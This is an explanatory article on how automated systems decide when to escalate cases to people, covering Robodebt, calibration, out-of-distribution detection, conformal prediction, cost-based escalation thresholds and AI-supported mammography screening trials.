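Averaging gives the right answer for anyone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Under these invented rules, it also works for someone who is on the benefit all year and whose income varies but stays between $150 and $1,150 a fortnight. Within that range, each extra dollar reduces the benefit by 50 cents, so it doesn't matter which fortnight the person earned it in. The method fails when income moves outside the range, or when the person earned some of it while not claiming.

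Many people who need welfare payments have that kind of income. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who wrote a report for the official inquiry, points out on Austaxpolicy that averaging is unlikely to be accurate for people without standard full-time hours. He singles out students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. A method that might pass a test on people with steady jobs could therefore fail often among the people the department applied it to.

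Correcting a debt was difficult. The scheme went back to the financial year 2010–11, so people might have to find payslips from years earlier. Some letters did not explain why or how a debt had arisen, and during certain periods they gave no phone number, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The inquiry also heard evidence that the welfare office refused to review debts unless people supplied payslips or bank statements. People who no longer had these documents could therefore do little about a debt, even if it had been calculated wrongly.

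The scheme also left so many recipients needing help that the department hired short-term employees who lacked the expertise to answer their questions. The department had largely replaced reviewing selected files before a debt arose with handling a much larger number of enquiries afterwards.

Mortgage Business reports that between July 2015 and November 2019 the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The government collected less than half of this. The New Daily (2023) reports that it wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

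The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, found that the scheme's use of income averaging was neither accurate nor lawful. Commissioner Catherine Holmes called the method "patently unreliable" when used without other evidence, in a preface reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Averaged income can still help to identify a file worth checking.

In June 2026 a judge approved A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 robodebt claimants. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The government planned a law to exempt the compensation from tax and income tests, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Without the income-test exemption, the compensation could count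 as income and reduce a person's benefits.

### From a question to an answer

In both Michigan and Australia, the software detected that two records disagreed. A disagreement can have many causes, including fraud, an honest mistake, uneven work, an employer's error or missing data, and somebody has to make enquiries to find out which. Both systems did ask the people concerned. But when no satisfactory reply came, Michigan's system treated the person as having committed fraud, and Australia's treated the person as having earned the same amount every fortnight. A software robot would do something similar if it filled in an invoice's missing order number with the number from the previous invoice.

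The system had no outcome for cases in which the agency still didn't know what had happened. A more sensitive detector would not have solved this problem, and might have produced more false debts.

Agencies have a reason to want a default, because enquiries take time and some lead nowhere. Michigan's reviewers often struggled to get weekly wage figures from employers. They then reversed the fraud finding because they had no evidence that the person had worked in those weeks. The agency could have defaulted to finding no fraud without such evidence from the start, though some real fraud would have gone unpunished.

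Whether a default is reasonable depends largely on what happens when it is wrong. If an insurer closes an application because the applicant hasn't answered a question, the applicant can usually apply again. In Michigan, the plaintiff who had stopped reading the agency's messages faced a demand for $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty.

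## How can a statistical model tell that a case is beyond it?

Michigan's fraud rules produced the same firm conclusion whether the evidence was good or bad. A statistical model learns from past cases instead of following written conditions, and it usually attaches a probability to each answer. Software can escalate a case when that probability is low, but this works only if the probability is low for the cases the model is likely to get wrong.

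### Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar ones

A case can be ambiguous, meaning that it fits more than one familiar category, or unfamiliar, meaning that it is unlike anything in the training data. Suppose a pet insurer covers only cats and dogs, and its model uses the animal's weight to classify each vet's bill as one or the other. A 7 kg animal is ambiguous because it could be a large cat or a small dog. The insurer already has many records of both, and more wouldn't settle the matter. But a bill for a lamb is unfamiliar, or an out-of-distribution input, because the model was trained on no records of lambs.

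The doubt about the 7 kg animal is an example of aleatoric uncertainty, which more data of the same kind cannot reduce. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* that the boundary between the two depends on what the model can observe. If the insurer also recorded each animal's height, many of the 7 kg cases would no longer be ambiguous. Similarly, one more question on the form would have separated the kidney donor from people with kidney disease.

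### Why a model can be 99% sure that a lamb is a dog

Suppose the insurer's model calculates the probability that an animal is a dog as 1 / (1 + e^(7 − w)), where w is its weight in kilograms. The probability that it is a cat is 1 minus that.

| Animal | Weight | Dog | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 4 kg | 5% | 95% |
| Large cat or small dog | 7 kg | 50% | 50% |
| Spaniel | 12 kg | 99% | 1% |
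| Lamb | 12 kg | 99% | 1% |
| Horse | 400 kg | almost 100% | almost 0% |

If the software escalates every case whose higher probability is below 90%, it will catch the 7 kg animal but miss the lamb and the horse. The two probabilities must add up to 100%, so the 99% only means that the animal is probably a dog if it is either a cat or a dog. The lamb weighs the same as the spaniel, so no calculation based on weight alone can separate them. The horse is far from every training example, yet the model gives it an even higher probability of being a dog because that probability rises with each extra kilogram.

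Larger models can have the same problem. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studies a common type of neural network whose output consists of straight-line pieces. It proves that, under a mild condition, multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings the network's confidence in some class arbitrarily close to 100%. The proof doesn't directly cover photographs, because pixel values have a maximum.

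Some model designs avoid this. Hein and colleagues also proved that networks which compare an input with stored examples give all classes nearly equal probabilities far from the training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, a 2023 paper, proves that adding an extra class to an ordinary network prevents arbitrarily high confidence there. These methods would help with the horse but not with the lamb, which isn't far from the training data.

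### The model's own probability

The simplest signal is the probability the model assigns to its most likely answer. A model is calibrated if these probabilities match its accuracy, so that answers assigned 90% are right 90% of the time. An organisation can check this by grouping past cases by probability and counting the right answers in each group. If only 80% of the answers assigned 95% were right, the software can report 80% for such cases in future.

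This check covers only the kinds of case in the test data. The pet insurer's model could be perfectly calibrated on cats and dogs and still assign 99% probability to its answer for the lamb.

Correcting the probabilities also does little to change which cases look most doubtful. If the correction keeps all cases in the same order, an insurer that escalates the 20% of cases with the lowest confidence will escalate the same ones as before. An insurer that escalates every case below 95% would escalate more cases than before. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) tested a standard correction on image classifiers. It brought the stated probabilities much closer to the actual accuracy but barely improved the choice of cases to accept.

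A model can also be badly calibrated and still rank cases usefully. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open mathematical problems that it had at least a 50% chance of solving. On the 87 valid problems, its average estimate was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved nine. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher (24%), compared with 5 of the other 70 (7%). Nine successes are too few for a precise estimate, and some of the problems were related. The scores were far too high to use as probabilities, but they could help a mathematician choose which problem to try first.

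### Disagreement among several models

Another approach is to train several models on the same data and escalate cases on which they disagree. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) analyses a strict version, which considers every model of a given type that gets all the training cases right and rejects any new case on which these models disagree. If one of these models is always right, the accepted cases contain no errors, because all the models agree with it on those cases.

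This result is strong, but it assumes that the training labels contain no mistakes and that one of the candidate models is perfect, conditions that rarely hold in practice. The rule can also reject too many cases. El-Yaniv and Wiener showed that some data would force it to reject every case when the models are linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions.

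Developers usually average the probabilities of a few neural networks trained from different random starting values. Of the four methods that Rabanser and Papernot compared, an ensemble of five networks was best at ranking the cases a model gets right above those it gets wrong.

An ensemble is less useful for unfamiliar cases, because all its members learn from the same data. Five versions of the pet insurer's model might put the boundary between cats and dogs anywhere from 6.5 to 7.5 kg. They would disagree about the 7 kg animal and all call the lamb a dog. More training data would bring the five boundaries closer together but would still include no lambs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) observed this effect in an experiment with images of airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, a method based on uncertainty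 about the model's parameters became worse at detecting unfamiliar images.

### Distance from the training data

Out-of-distribution detectors estimate directly how unusual a case is. The pet insurer could compare each weight with the usual range for cats and dogs, which would catch the horse. For models with many inputs, detectors often use the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from an input to the average of the nearest class, adjusted for how much each feature normally varies and how the features vary together. Other detectors estimate density, or how common similar inputs are in the training data.

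A common measure of a detector is its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen unfamiliar input a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

Li and colleagues argue that detectors built on a classifier should test whether an input comes from a different source than the training data, but don't. Some measure whether the input's features are unusual, and others measure uncertainty about which known label fits. In one test, they trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so its features for the two were almost the same.

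They found similar problems in 14 larger models trained on ImageNet, a big collection of labelled photographs. When they set the cut-off to pass 95% of familiar images, detectors based on the models' uncertainty also passed more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average. The uncertainty scores were also high for familiar photographs that showed several objects, because more than one label was correct. A workflow would escalate these cases unnecessarily.

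Li and colleagues also tested the obvious remedies. One was to add an "anything else" category and train it on examples. They trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the examples of anything else. The network put bottles and cans in the extra category but often failed to put hamsters and mice there, which are more like porcupines. Another remedy was to train the model to be unsure about a broad set of unrelated images. This improved detection on most tests but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images. Larger models trained on more data did better, though even the largest made errors that no detector using its features could avoid.

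A detector can appear to fail because the test treats familiar cases as unfamiliar. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) tested a detector on scanned documents and got an AUROC of 0.326, much worse than guessing. The test counted memos as unfamiliar, although the model had trained on them. When Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911. The plain Mahalanobis distance scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on memos, résumés, forms and scientific documents when each was new to the model. That could help a company whose post sometimes includes a new kind of form.

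The corrected tests also support part of Li and colleagues' argument. Across 19 settings, a classifier trained on labelled examples of the new class separated it from the familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without such examples matched it. On newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, the detectors scored only 0.51 to 0.60. An organisation has no labelled examples of unforeseen exceptions, so it can't count on a detector to find them. A detector can still catch some if they differ from familiar cases in the features that the model happens to use.

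A model can also be right about an unfamiliar case. It may read scans from a new hospital well, and escalating all of them would waste the reviewers' time. According to *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, a 2026 paper, recent studies show that methods designed to detect out-of-distribution inputs are generally worse at predicting a model's errors. It therefore makes sense to use the model's own probability for ambiguous cases and a distance measure for unfamiliar ones. But when Li and colleagues added the two scores, the result was better on some data and no better on others.

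### Signals from language models

Language models can answer in free text, so there may be no fixed list of labels with a probability for each. Users also can't see the internal probabilities of many commercial models. The easiest alternative is to ask the model how confident it is.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, did this with 15 models and 200 multiple-choice questions. Some needed calculation or spatial reasoning, and others were almost impossible to know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. They scored the answers with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that says 90% scores 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong, so lower is better.

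| | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 |
| Guessing at random and stating 25% | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time. Such guessing is perfectly calibrated, so the Brier score rewards knowing the answers as well as being calibrated. The human figure comes from one person who had internet access and a minute per question. The best models' stated confidence was informative on this test, but an organisation can't assume the same of the model it uses, or of other tasks. ChatGPT's estimates for the mathematical problems were also stated confidence.

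Another method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Comparing the text alone would treat "10 cents" and "$0.10" as different answers. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in 2023, compares meanings instead. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed it into a way to detect some kinds of false answer in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. *HalluScan*, a 2026 benchmark, describes a procedure in which the software samples several answers and groups two together if each implies the other. The software then calculates −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers in each group.

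Suppose an insurer's chatbot answers a question about a claim deadline ten times. Six answers mean two years, three mean one year, and one means five years. With natural logarithms, the semantic entropy is −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) ≈ 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and about 2.30 if all ten differed.

Semantic entropy misses errors that the model makes consistently. Farquhar and colleagues use it to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are wrong and arbitrary. If the chatbot has learned an outdated deadline, it may give the same wrong answer ten times, so the entropy is 0. Liang and colleagues give an example in which a small model's sampled answers to a mathematical question agreed on a wrong result, although its internal state indicated uncertainty. In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) use the raw scores from which a model calculates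 its probabilities, and report significantly better detection of false answers. Both approaches need access to the model's internals.

The measure can also be high when nothing is wrong. A question may have several good answers, or one answer may be a more precise version of another. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence*, a 2026 paper, gives the example of "in the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century". The first implies the second but not vice versa, so the method counts them as separate meanings.

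Varied answers also don't reveal whether the problem lies in the question or in the model's knowledge. "Who won the championship in 2024?" is ambiguous because it doesn't name the sport, while a clear question about an obscure fact may be too hard for the model. The two cases need different responses, because a customer can clarify an ambiguous question but usually can't supply a missing fact. *Mind the Ambiguity*, a 2026 paper on medical questions, cites evidence that methods that measure total uncertainty become much less reliable when questions are ambiguous. *From Answers to Interpretations*, also from 2026, proposes listing a question's possible meanings without answering any of them. This method detected ambiguity better and needed much less computation.

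### Coverage and accuracy

Whatever signal it uses, an organisation can rank its cases by confidence and let the model decide only the highest-ranked ones. Researchers call this selective classification. Coverage is the share of all cases that the model decides, and the error on accepted cases is the share of those decisions that are wrong. The table shows an invented model that would get 100 of 1,000 claims wrong if it decided all of them.

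| Claims accepted, most confident first | Coverage | Wrong decisions | Error on accepted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 100 | 10% |
| 800 | 80% | 40 | 5% |
| 600 | 60% | 12 | 2% |
| 300 | 30% | 3 | 1% |

El-Yaniv and Wiener call the plot of error against coverage the risk-coverage curve. The best point on it depends on what mistakes and reviews cost. With a perfect ordering, the model would accept its 900 correct decisions before any of the wrong ones, so it could reach 90% coverage without an error. Rabanser and Papernot compared real models with this ideal and found that they fell further short of it as new data became less like the training data, for example when a model for detecting cancer received images from a different hospital.

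Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) showed in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* that the method could work with modern networks. A user sets the highest acceptable error rate, and the system rejects as many cases as necessary to meet it. On ImageNet, they guaranteed with 99.9% probability that the error rate would be at most 2% while the model still decided almost 60% of the images. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the model's five best guesses, which is easier than getting it right on the first guess.

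These are averages, and escalation may help some groups much more than others. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this on five image and text datasets in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. One task was to judge how two sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. As coverage fell from 100% to 50%, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group but from 77% to 95% in the next-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 percentage points. On another task, predicting hair colour from photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell as the model rejected more cases.

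A model can be confidently wrong about a group if it relies on a misleading clue. Jones and colleagues give the example of chest X-rays that show fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model may learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It may then be highly confident that a patient with fluid but no tube is healthy, and an escalation rule based on confidence would not send that X-ray to a doctor. These patients most need a doctor's review because their condition may be undiagnosed.

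Jones and colleagues also found a partial remedy. When they trained models to reach similar accuracy in every group before any escalation, escalating more cases improved accuracy in all the groups. But this training requires knowing which group each training case belongs to, so a hospital that hasn't separated patients with tubes from those without can't use it for those groups.

### Conformal prediction

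Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a list of plausible labels, with a guarantee about how often the list contains the right one. Suppose an insurer's model sorts letters into claims, complaints and cancellations, and the insurer wants the list to omit the right label at most 10% of the time. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the standard procedure, which works as follows.

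1. Employees label 99 letters that the model did not see in training. These are the calibration cases.
2. For each one, the software calculates a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label. If the model gave a claim an 85% probability of being a claim, the score is 0.15.
3. The software sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as the cut-off, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Suppose this score is 0.60.
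4. For a new letter, the software lists every label whose score would be no higher than 0.60, which means every label with a probability of at least 40%.
5. It processes the letter if the list contains exactly one label and escalates it otherwise.

| New letter | Claim | Complaint | Cancellation | Labels that pass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill for a windscreen | 92% | 5% | 3% | Claim | Process |
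| Complaint about a slow claim | 48% | 44% | 8% | Claim, complaint | Escalate |
| Barely legible scan | 38% | 35% | 27% | None | Escalate |
| Court summons | 90% | 7% | 3% | Claim | Process |

If the new letter comes from the same source as the 99 calibration letters, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when the software sorts all the scores together. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest, in which case the correct label passes (ties can only raise this chance). This guarantee holds even for a bad model, but a bad model will produce long or uninformative lists, so the insurer will have to escalate many more letters.

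The 90% is an average over possible calibration letters and new letters, so it may not hold for every kind of letter. Angelopoulos and Bates note that this simple version tends to miss the right label too often in difficult groups and less often than allowed in easy ones. They describe a variant meant to avoid this, which adds labels from the most likely down until their combined probability reaches a calibrated level.

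The method also does not guarantee an error rate of at most 10% among the letters that the software processes by itself. Suppose 400 of 1,000 new letters get exactly one label, and the right label is missing from 100 of the 1,000 lists. If all 100 mistakes are among those 400 letters, a quarter of the automatic decisions will be wrong, even though the method has met its 10% target across all 1,000 letters. An insurer that cares about the accuracy of its automatic decisions should therefore measure their error rate separately.

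The software can mishandle a new case that doesn't resemble the calibration cases, such as the court summons. None of the three labels is right for the summons, but the model gives "claim" a high probability, so the software processes the letter as a claim. The insurer can label new letters from time to time and recalculate the cut-off, which will help if many of its letters have changed. This will rarely help with a summons that arrives once in 5,000 letters, because a sample of 99 has only about a 2% chance of including one.

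## How sure should a system be before it acts alone?

Even with well-calibrated probabilities, an organisation has to choose an *escalation threshold*. The software passes a case to a person when its estimated probability of being right is below this threshold. The organisation can calculate the best threshold from the costs of a review and of a mistake.

### The cost formula

Suppose an insurer's software is about to pay a claim, and the probability that paying is right is p. A review costs c and a wrong action costs w. If the software escalates, the insurer pays c, assuming for now that reviewers are always right. If the software acts alone, the insurer loses w with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)w. Acting alone is cheaper when (1 − p)w is less than c, or when p is greater than 1 − c/w.

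If a review costs 5 and an error costs 100, the threshold is 1 − 5/100, or 95%. Only the ratio matters, so a review costing 50 and an error costing 1,000 would give the same threshold.

C. K. Chow derived this rule, now known as Chow's rule, in 1957 for machines that read printed characters, and analysed it further in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that software can follow the rule without knowing the exact probability. If the threshold is 80%, the software should act whether the probability is 88% or 96%, so accuracy matters most near the threshold.

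*Act or Escalate* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) restates the rule for language-model agents. It proves that 1 − c/w is the only threshold that minimises the expected cost if the probabilities are calibrated, and that a constant bias in either direction raises the cost. Suppose the insurer's software overstates every probability by 4 percentage points. It will act on cases that it has only a 91% chance of getting right. A case with a true chance of 92% will cost 8 on average, when a review would have cost 5. If the software understates every probability by 4 points, it will escalate every case with a true chance below 99%. A case at 97% will cost 5 to review, when acting alone would have cost 3 on average.

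### When reviewers make mistakes

Now suppose reviewers decide 3% of escalated cases wrongly. Each escalation then costs 5 for the review plus an average of 3 for the reviewer's mistakes, or 8 in total. The threshold falls to 1 − 8/100, or 92%. In general, the threshold is 1 − c/w − e, where e is the reviewers' error rate.

| Software's chance of being right | Cost of acting alone | Cost of escalating, perfect reviewers | Cost of escalating, 3% errors | Cheaper with 3% errors |
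|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 5 | 8 | Escalate |
| 94% | 6 | 5 | 8 | Act alone |
| 97% | 3 | 5 | 8 | Act alone |

If the reviewers get worse, the software should act alone more often. It is no more reliable than before, but the reviewers now make more mistakes on the cases it sends them.

An insurer has to measure its reviewers' error rate on the cases that the software would escalate, which are probably harder than average. If it tests the reviewers on a random sample instead, it may underestimate their errors and escalate too many cases.

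### Costs that vary, and who pays them

Using a single threshold means treating every mistake as equally costly. Suppose a shop's software issues refunds, a review costs $5 and the shop loses the full amount of any wrong refund. To skip review, the software then needs to be at least 75% sure that a $20 refund is correct, 95% sure for a $100 refund and 99.95% sure for a $10,000 refund. A $4 refund is never worth reviewing. Review costs can vary too, because some cases take longer or need a specialist. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which the cost of declining to decide a case automatically depends on the case.

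Very high thresholds are difficult to test. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.05%, the shop would have to check about 6,000 comparable refunds and find no mistakes, and few shops issue that many $10,000 refunds.

One kind of mistake may also be worse than another. Suppose wrongly accusing someone of benefit fraud costs 500, missing a fraud costs 100 and a review costs 5. The software should rule that a case is fraud only when the probability of fraud is above 99%, drop the case only when it is below 5%, and send everything in between to a person. Michigan's system had no such middle range for people who didn't answer its questionnaire.

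These calculations are easy because the costs are invented. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that organisations usually don't know their costs, and that Chow's rule requires exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. It proposes starting from limits on the share of cases the software may reject. This is more practical, but choosing a limit still implies a judgement about the cost of reviews relative to mistakes.

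The formula also does not specify whose costs to count. Suppose a wrong debt notice costs a welfare agency 20 to correct and costs the recipient 480 in lost money and time. If a review costs 5, the threshold is 75% when the agency counts only its own costs and 99% when it also counts the recipient's. The agency's threshold will be too low unless somebody makes it count the harm to recipients.

### Actions that always need a person

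The formula is particularly hard to apply to irreversible actions. If a mistake costs 1 million and a review costs 5, the threshold is 99.9995%, which no organisation can realistically test. A model may also output a probability that high for a case it was never built to handle, just as the pet insurer's model classified a horse as a dog with near certainty.

Some designers escalate certain actions to a human regardless of the system's confidence, such as permanently deleting records or sending a large payment abroad. Insurers do something similar when they send every application above a set amount to an underwriter.

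Escalating a case to a human reviewer makes sense if the reviewer can learn something the software cannot, for example by calling the customer. If the reviewer sees only the same data and is less accurate than the software, escalation can make the decision worse. It also takes time that reviewers could spend on more doubtful cases.

Sometimes it is better to make the action reversible. A bank might hold a payment for a day so that the customer can cancel it. If this cuts the cost of a mistake from 10,000 to 100 and a review costs 5, the confidence threshold for acting alone falls from 99.95% to 95%.

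### Learning to defer

A threshold based only on the model's confidence doesn't account for how accurate reviewers are on different kinds of cases. Suppose an insurer's model has an 85% chance of classifying each of two letters correctly. One is handwritten, and reviewers get 98% of handwritten letters right. The other is in Hungarian, which nobody in the office reads well, and reviewers get 70% of those right. A review again costs 5 and an error costs 100.

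| Letter | Cost of acting alone | Cost of escalating | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 15 | 5 + 2 = 7 | Escalate |
| Hungarian | 15 | 5 + 30 = 35 | Act alone |

The 92% threshold would send both letters to a reviewer. *Learning to defer* instead uses past decisions to predict which cases the reviewer is likely to decide better than the software. The software should escalate a case if the reviewer's chance of being right exceeds its own by more than c/w, here 5 percentage points. If the reviewer is always right, this condition becomes Chow's rule.

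Madras, Pitassi and Zemel set out this approach in *Predict Responsibly* in 2018. In 2020 Mozannar and Sontag introduced a way to train the model and the escalation rule together. With enough data and a flexible enough model, their method leads to the best division of work. Joint training lets the model become more accurate on the cases people find hard, even if it becomes less accurate on those it will pass to them.

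*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) extends the idea to several reviewers. An experiment in the paper used photographs in ten categories that people had labelled. It combined the labels into three groups, treated each group as one expert and added errors so that each expert was good at only some categories. The penalty was 0.05 for consulting an expert and 1 for an expert's mistake, the same ratio as in the insurer's example. The software learned to send images to better-suited experts, and the experts it chose were substantially more accurate than those chosen by the comparison methods.

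The experts were partly artificial, which is common because data on real decisions are scarce. Developers need to know both what a reviewer decided and what the right answer was. A workflow normally records reviewers' decisions only on the cases it escalates, so the records don't show how the reviewers would have done on the rest. If a reviewer is right about 90% of the time, measuring that accuracy to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 140 checked decisions. Measuring 20 reviewers on each of ten kinds of case would take about 28,000, and some of the reviewers would leave before the insurer had collected them.

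*Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) addresses cases where only a few examples of people's decisions are available. Giving software more experts to defer to can cause underfitting, in which a model fails to learn even the patterns in its training data. *When More Experts Hurt* (2026) concerns this problem.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast cancer screening provides stronger evidence about where to set the threshold, because later diagnoses reveal many of the missed cases. European programmes generally have two radiologists read each mammogram, although few of the women screened have cancer. MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, tested whether an AI score could identify which mammograms needed both radiologists.

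*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, reports interim results from a study in which software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 to 10, they first read the images unaided and then looked at the suspicious areas the software had marked. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination without AI. The software failed to score 0.8% of the examinations in the AI group, and these received the standard reading.

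The software never cleared a woman by itself. At least one person read every scan, and radiologists made every decision to recall a woman for more tests. Lång and colleagues considered this a practical way to meet legal requirements and limit false alarms.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two groups between April 2021 and December 2022, and the analysis left out 19 of them. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it correctly cleared. Interval cancers are those that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

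| | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant. It held across age groups, across breast densities and for invasive cancers, but not for in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue.

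Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, and it narrowly met that target.

The workload figures come from the interim analysis of about 80,000 women. Radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI group, 44.3% fewer than the 83,231 in the comparison group. They found 244 cancers with AI and 203 without it, and the false positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. Of the 41 additional cancers, 22 were in situ. Some in situ cancers would never cause harm, so finding more of them is not always a benefit.

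The trial is good evidence that this combination of software and radiologists worked well, but it tested the score and the marks together. The higher sensitivity may have come largely from the marks and from radiologists knowing the score, while the choice between one reader and two may mainly have saved work. All the readings took place at one centre, where 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience in breast imaging.

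### What the remaining reader found

The interim results also show what the single reader contributed at different scores.

| AI score | Women | Readers | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 72.3 |

Radiologists had to read about 5,000 examinations with scores of 1 to 7 to find one cancer. This takes 100 hours at 50 readings an hour, the rate that Lång and colleagues assume. By the cost formula, reading these examinations is worthwhile if finding one of these cancers at screening is worth more than 100 hours of a radiologist's time. For examinations with scores of 8 and 9, finding one cancer takes about four hours.

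Radiologists also have information that the software lacks. They recalled 440 women with scores of 1 to 9, 114 of them because of symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump. A programme that let AI clear scans alone would need another way to follow up such reports.

Other programmes set different thresholds. A Norwegian trial of 150,000 women uses the same brand of software but has two radiologists read mammograms that score 8 to 10, according to BiotechHunter's *Artificial Intelligence in Mammography Screening in Norway*. Those scoring above 9.8 go to a consensus meeting whatever the readers think. In routine screening in Denmark's Capital Region, a single radiologist reads the roughly 70% of mammograms with the lowest risk, and the reading workload has fallen by 33.4%, according to the University of Copenhagen's *AI successfully helps detecting more breast cancers around Danish capital*.

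A threshold can also move work to a later step. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* includes a study in which AI replaced the second radiologist. This halved the initial readings but increased the number of scans needing arbitration by 305%. With a stricter threshold for flagging cancer, the increase was 113%.

### When AI clears scans alone

A Spanish study of 31,301 women went further than the Swedish trial by letting AI alone classify low-risk scans as normal, while two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that, compared with standard double reading, this strategy cut radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised cancer detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, but also raised recalls from 48 to 55 per 1,000. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists'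 breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* reports that the researchers want automated checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the AI before programmes adopt such a system.

Most other evidence comes from applying software to old scans whose outcomes are already known. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) reports that in a Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations, sending only high-risk scans to a radiologist would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. The results depend heavily on the threshold. *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence* found that clearing the lowest-scoring 19% of scans would have missed no cancers, while clearing 53% would have missed seven, or about 10%.

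In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) compare thresholds while allowing for radiologists' mistakes. They scored 114,229 American mammograms, including 864 from women who were diagnosed with cancer within a year. Some of the cancers that AI would have missed don't count as additional misses, because the radiologists had missed them too.

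| | Clear scores up to 0.05 | Clear scores up to 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in caseload | 36% | 75% |
| Cancers among cleared scans | 49 | 223 |
| Of these, found by radiologists originally | 30 | 141 |
| Estimated additional missed cancers | 0 | 121 |

The last row assumes that radiologists with fewer scans to read would find 30% of the cancers they had previously missed in the scans they still read. Bernstein and colleagues chose this figure only as an illustration. If radiologists found 10% instead, the lower threshold would lead to about 17 additional missed cancers, not zero.

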